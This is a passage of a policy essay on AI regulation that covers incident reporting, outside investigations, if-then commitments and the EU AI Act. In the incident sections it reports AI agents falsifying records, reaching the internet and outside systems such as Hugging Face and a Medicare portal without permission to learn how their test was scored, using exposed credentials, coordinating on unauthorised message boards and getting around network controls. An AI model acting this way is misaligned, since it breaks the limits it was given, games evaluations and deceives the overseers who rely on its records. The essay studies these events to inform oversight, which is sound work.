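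A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its safety controls. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it examined. But the clause applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, a condition that lawyers could dispute at length.

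Suppose instead that a law had required a report within 15 days of a model getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI's models had done so by 26 May, so a report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the breach. Officials might have ignored it, but they could also have used it to warn other developers. METR notes that other companies' agents have set up unauthorised message boards too.

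A threshold that low would produce many reports of trivial events. A rule could require a few lines about a near miss and a full report only when someone outside the company is affected or the same failure keeps happening. The full report should also contain more than SB 53 requires. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies must report the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved a frontier model, which they could do in a paragraph.

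The most useful findings may need much more space to explain. Before the breach, for example, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test the agents were taking. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This suggests developers should remove impossible tasks from their tests or give a model an acceptable way to give up.

### What governments learned late

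Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that OpenAI was in touch with the US government after learning of the breach. A spokesperson said the company had been transparent with the authorities. But the public record doesn't show that any government knew in May or June what OpenAI's team had seen.

OpenAI's understanding also kept changing. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said it had found "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. By late September it was notifying dozens of organisations, including some governments, about a wider range of behaviour. MeriTalk cites press reports that the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were affected. A reporting law should therefore require updates as well as a first notice, and it shouldn't punish a company if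 an honest early account turns out to be incomplete.

Australia waited longer for a report. An AI accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not receive a report until September. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion into its systems by the time OpenAI identified its own role, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. A government that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to find and report it.

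SB 53 would not necessarily have helped Australia. Its deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that checks its records late can report late. The law also does not list foreign governments among the authorities with which California may share a report. A better rule would require developers to notify affected organisations directly, wherever they are, and, after one serious incident, to search their records promptly for similar ones.

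### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files agents had exchanged. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

This was much more access than outsiders usually get, and it led to a better explanation than the company's own. In July, OpenAI had said its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that motive.

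However, the investigators could not choose what to investigate. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about a period that OpenAI defined as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records came from its last week. The investigation therefore did not cover the late-May sighting or a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems. It also did not cover the questions a regulator would most want to answer, which are how good the company's safeguards, its response and its plans to prevent a repeat were.

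METR's team could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. Nor could they search the company's systems directly. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limitations of that set, the company invited them back and gave them a much larger one. METR says each of the two return visits led it to revise its report significantly, so an investigation limited to the planned two days would have been considerably worse.

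OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. But METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Because METR disclosed all this, readers can judge its independence.

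A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* calls OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader suggests that the law should force companies to accept an outside investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. The suggestion is modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's invitation.

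The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says a thorough investigation requires: the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. A law could guarantee these and let the regulator decide which questions the investigation should answer. It would also need to require companies to preserve the models, since a company could otherwise delete the most important evidence.

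Outside evaluators could also work inside a company all the time instead of arriving after an accident. An evaluator with standing access to internal test records might have seen the May activity and told someone who understood it. But embedded evaluators could come to depend on the company's goodwill, as METR's candid account of its drafting suggests. A government can reduce this risk by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on developers, and giving them the right to contact the regulator without the company's permission.

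### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers can study many AI models without an invitation, but may break the developer's terms of service by doing so. To find out whether someone could misuse a model, researchers often have to try to get around its safeguards. The developer can respond by closing their accounts or suing them, and this risk is most likely to deter researchers without a large institution behind them.

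In May 2024, 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in favour of a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. Under this rule, developers could not sue researchers who followed rules of conduct, acted in good faith and reported any flaw responsibly. Computer security research in the United States already has similar protection. A good law would also limit developers' ability to close researchers' accounts.

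The main objection to a safe harbour is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Conditions can deal with much of this, for example by requiring people to test only their own accounts, leave other users' data alone and tell the developer before publishing. Limiting the safe harbour to university staff would make it easier to police but would exclude many of the independent researchers and journalists who find flaws.

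Models can refuse to help even good-faith investigators. Hugging Face tried to use American companies' models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model. METR's team had the same problem until OpenAI switched off some filters for them. Governments could require developers to give verified investigators and victims of attacks fast access. Neither this nor a safe harbour would let outsiders study unreleased models like the one behind most of the breach, so governments would still need a power to inspect those.

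### Testing the objections

Critics of disclosure laws worry about cost. The METR investigation gives some indication of what outside scrutiny costs. It used three people, six days and $400,000 of computing, a minor expense for a frontier developer. A full yearly audit would cost more, and even simple documents can burden a small company. SB 53 limits that burden by placing most of its duties on large developers. Smaller companies whose models pass its threshold for computing power must still report critical safety incidents, but need to publish only a high-level report.

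The fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules is realistic. Metz and Stone report that the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents prompted some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. But disclosure could also help the industry, because two years of mandatory reports with few serious incidents would give opponents of new rules much better evidence than they have now.

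Trade secrets are a better reason for caution, since a leaked description of a model's training or security could help competitors and attackers. METR's report used a workable compromise: OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. It also described most of the other redactions in general terms. A law could similarly require companies to explain every redaction and let an independent reader see the full text.

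It is harder to ensure that anyone reads the reports. METR's team had too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team did not notice for some time. An agency that received similar records from several companies would need skilled staff and its own computing power. Legislators should fund the agency when they create the reporting duty, and require it to reply to each serious report by a fixed date. If they can't afford this, they should ask for fewer reports.

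The most troubling objection is that a duty to disclose dangers gives companies a reason not to look for them. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue them. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, an American case that Ford lost partly because of its own internal documents. SB 53 could make this worse, because a developer has nothing to report until it discovers an incident.

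Legislators can respond by requiring companies to look for problems. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its training records with improved monitoring and found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training. A law could require such monitoring from the start and treat a company as having discovered whatever competent monitoring would have revealed. Protecting whistleblowers also helps, since staff may know about problems that managers would rather not know about. According to National Law Review, SB 53 bans retaliation, requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, and entitles employees who win a case to their legal fees.

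Legislators also have to decide how far courts may use the reports. If a frank report can lose a company a lawsuit, its lawyers will disclose as little as possible. American law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI incident reports would encourage candour but might make it harder for victims to prove their case. It would also conflict with the proposal to let courts compare developers' documents, unless it protected only incident reports and not routine safety documents.

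## Tying action to evidence in advance, and revising rules

Once a worrying test result arrives, everyone can see who would lose out from each response, and those people have a reason to dispute the evidence. An if-then rule reduces this problem by committing decision-makers in advance to a specific action if specific evidence appears. For example, flood agencies order an evacuation once a river reaches a set height.

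### Agreeing without a shared forecast

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments for AI in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

Suppose one legislator expects such a model next year and another expects that none will ever appear. Both can support the rule without agreeing on the forecast, the first because it would soon bring in safeguards and the second because it would require little beyond the tests.

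They still have to agree that the capability would be dangerous. Someone who thinks attackers lack materials rather than advice may reject the safeguards even if a model crosses the threshold. The rule also does little for people who fear a danger that no test would reveal in time.

The forum essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing such rules in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour, and that AI has since shown it. The essay chooses its conditions with hindsight, so it can't show that anyone would have agreed to them in 2020. But it fairly warns that people can move an unwritten threshold without noticing.

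### A complete rule for biological risk

A usable rule has seven parts. The draft below is for a national regulator, and its numbers are only illustrations.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The model's score on unpublished questions about laboratory problems, followed by a randomised trial in which novices attempt harmless substitute tasks |
| Threshold | Safeguards start if the model scores as well as the median specialist. They continue unless the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, that the model doubles novices' success rate |
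| Who measures | A state AI institute, with full access to the model and funding from a levy on developers |
| Who decides | The head of the regulator, who publishes the reasons |
| Action | The developer blocks dangerous biological requests, offers vetted biologists separate access, and protects the model from theft. If it can't, it doesn't release the model |
| Deadline | The institute reports the score within 14 days, and the regulator decides within another seven. If it doesn't decide, the safeguards apply automatically. The trial ends within nine months |
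| Way back | The safeguards end if the trial rules out a doubling, but only for that model and weaker ones |

The draft uses two tests because neither is enough alone. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most quick biology tests. It says it can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing doesn't show the risk is high either. New models arrive faster than laboratory trials can finish, so the draft also specifies what happens during the trial.

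The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. The 2026 laboratory trial described earlier did not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, so the safeguards would have stayed under this draft. If the regulator had to prove a doubling before requiring safeguards, it could not have required any.

A trial also needs to be large enough to clear a harmless model. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in that trial, and AI makes no difference, the institute would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. If 20% could complete the tasks without AI, about 130 in each group would be enough. The institute should therefore try out the tasks before fixing the threshold.

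Suppose instead that the rule applied to any model that gives "meaningful help" with biological weapons. After the same trial, the developer could point to the core tasks, which fewer people completed with AI than without it, and a critic could point to the individual steps, where the AI group usually did better. Both would be right, and they would still be having the argument the rule was meant to settle, now with a product launch at stake.

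A rule can also fail because it names no one to make the decision. If the institute reports that the model has passed the threshold and the developer disputes the method, a minister can ask for a second opinion while the model stays on sale. Similarly, the European Commission can leave a qualified alert from its scientific panel unanswered. If the safeguards take effect automatically after 21 days, the developer no longer benefits from delay.

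A procedure for lifting restrictions protects legitimate users, such as biologists whose requests the filters block by mistake. It also helps prevent restrictions from being lifted through private deals. The US government had no such procedure in June 2026, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that it ended its restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI through informal negotiations.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

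Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy linked levels of capability to sets of safeguards, and the company committed to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic says the need to comply with the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it has used on relevant models since May 2025.

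On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the pledge to pause. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned some stronger ones, including protection against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also raised the next threshold for AI research from a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

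Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly. The hardest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organisation RAND had called its highest security standard "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report a further reason, that burdensome thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit reaching them.

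The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

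Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended the exception to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund regret the loss of the pledge because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was unacceptable but released the model anyway, the report would attract much less attention. They still came to see the new policy more favourably, partly because Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months. But Anthropic mostly evaluates itself, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

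A government could solve part of this problem with a law that binds every developer. This would remove the argument about competitors, at least within one country, but it would not make the thresholds less ambiguous. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for such a law.

### OpenAI releases a model it rated Critical

OpenAI's framework classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security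 rules, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had used two previously unknown flaws during a test, and had built an attack on a well-protected browser that let it run commands on the computer. OpenAI released the model later that month, but at first limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

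A Critical rating would not necessarily have prevented this, even under the 2023 version of the framework. As Karnofsky quotes it, that version allowed further development only of models rated High or below after safeguards, so a dangerous model could go ahead if its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy.

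Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says the rating raised new questions about how to release such models safely. The weakest part of the rule is the word "sufficiently". OpenAI defined the danger in some detail, but its announcement didn't specify how well the safeguards had to work, and the company judged its own product. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and can close accounts, so the true risk is lower, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether it is low enough.

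The rule did slow OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and held back one large training run until 28 August. In September the company also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around network controls, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report from IT之家. So a developer can pause despite competition, at least briefly and for a specific fault, though the pause Anthropic had feared was much longer.

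Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. Some revision is sensible, because people learn most about a threshold when they get near it. But that is also when a company has most to gain from weakening it. A regulator could require developers to publish the old and new versions, explain the changes, and apply the old version to any model already in testing.

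OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began in November to let four outside groups, including METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside. This improves the measurement, but a government that also wants an independent decision about release would have to give someone outside the company the power to block it.

### Building revision into law

The simplest way for legislators to make a law easier to correct is to set a date by which the government must review it and report. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the Commission to consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A review takes little effort, but a government can publish one without changing the law.

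A sunset clause is stronger because the law lapses unless legislators renew it. It also makes early action easier to justify. In the earlier example of expensive safeguards, waiting for a study was better than acting early only if the law would last for many years. But renewal can become automatic, or a useful law can lapse because the legislature is busy. The US Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance powers in 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

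Delegated powers let an agency change technical details without a new statute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer of such a model has extra duties. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years developers could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the operations, and the presumption would not cover the new model. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops, but the European Parliament and the Council of member governments can each veto the change. A developer whose model passes the threshold can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

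This is much faster than amending the Act, but it lets officials decide which companies a law covers, in a process that few voters follow. Legislators can limit the risk by letting the agency change the number but not the law's purpose, and by requiring it to publish its evidence.

Pilot schemes test rules on a small scale. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision, and both learn which duties are workable. Companies that volunteer may be more careful than others, so a successful pilot doesn't prove that a rule will work for everyone. According to *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026), the EU has postponed the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027, which also delays any lessons governments could draw from them.

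### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

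The European Commission explained in its proposal that countries had been slow to appoint authorities and that the technical standards companies would use to comply were missing. It warned that this could raise costs and slow innovation. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, confirms in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) that the standards were unfinished and that many people thought the old date was unworkable. She says the change also responded to industry demands.

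Critics of the delay focus on systems sold before it ends. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) points out that the duties don't apply to most systems already on the market unless someone significantly modifies them. A hiring system sold before December 2027 could therefore stay outside the law indefinitely, which gives companies a reason to launch risky products early. Soares also cites a report by two campaign groups that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% with non-governmental organisations. At one event, officials polled participants on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome".

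Other critics wanted larger changes. Raposo (2026) thinks, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

None of the official reasons for the delay is new evidence that high-risk systems are safer than legislators had thought. Some delay makes sense because companies can't follow unfinished standards, but that doesn't explain why systems sold during the delay should be exempt from the duties. Industry pressure may explain this, though the exemption also follows from a clause in the original Act, and counts of industry meetings show access rather than influence.

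New evidence did affect another part of the same law. After users of the chatbot Grok generated millions of sexual deepfakes, legislators added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI tools that create such images without consent. The harm was visible and recent, and the banned tools had few defenders.

The Commission originally proposed something close to an if-then rule. The duties would start once standards or other support were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for and give nobody a reason to delay the standards. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027. It could prepare by naming someone to issue interim instructions if the standards miss a deadline.

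### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a general problem in controlling technology. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This adds to the evidence dilemma, because acting becomes harder while people wait for evidence.

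A regulator should want stronger evidence of safety before an irreversible release than before a reversible one. Anthropic was able to withdraw two models in June 2026 because it ran them on computers it controlled. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no government can recall every copy.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. If-then rules help because people agree on them before they know exactly whom the rules will burden. But the same dilemma affects the rules. Anthropic gave up little by promising to pause in 2023, when the higher thresholds were far off, and it withdrew the promise before reaching them.

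### Judging the process afterwards

The outcome of a decision doesn't by itself show whether the process was good, because luck also affects the outcome. If an adviser put the chance of an attack at 10% and none came, that doesn't show that the adviser was wrong. An audit should therefore examine what officials knew and did at the time.

| Question | What the records should contain | Warning sign |
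|---|---|---|
| Did officials state the disagreement? | The disputed claims, with each side's estimates and reasons | A single figure, or a statement that "experts agree" |
| Did advisers and researchers disclose their interests? | Funding, jobs, shares and access to models, with dates | A blanket statement that nobody had a conflict |
| Did officials set the standard of evidence before they knew the result? | A dated threshold and the action it would trigger | A threshold that changed after the test |
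| Did new evidence change anything? | Each later finding, and what officials did about it | Reviews that always confirm the original decision |

The last question needs care because new evidence can support the existing rule. The auditor should ask officials which finding would have changed their minds and whether anyone looked for it. The audit should take place on a date fixed when the decision was made. Someone who took no part in the decision should carry it out, because people who know how events turned out tend to remember having expected that outcome.
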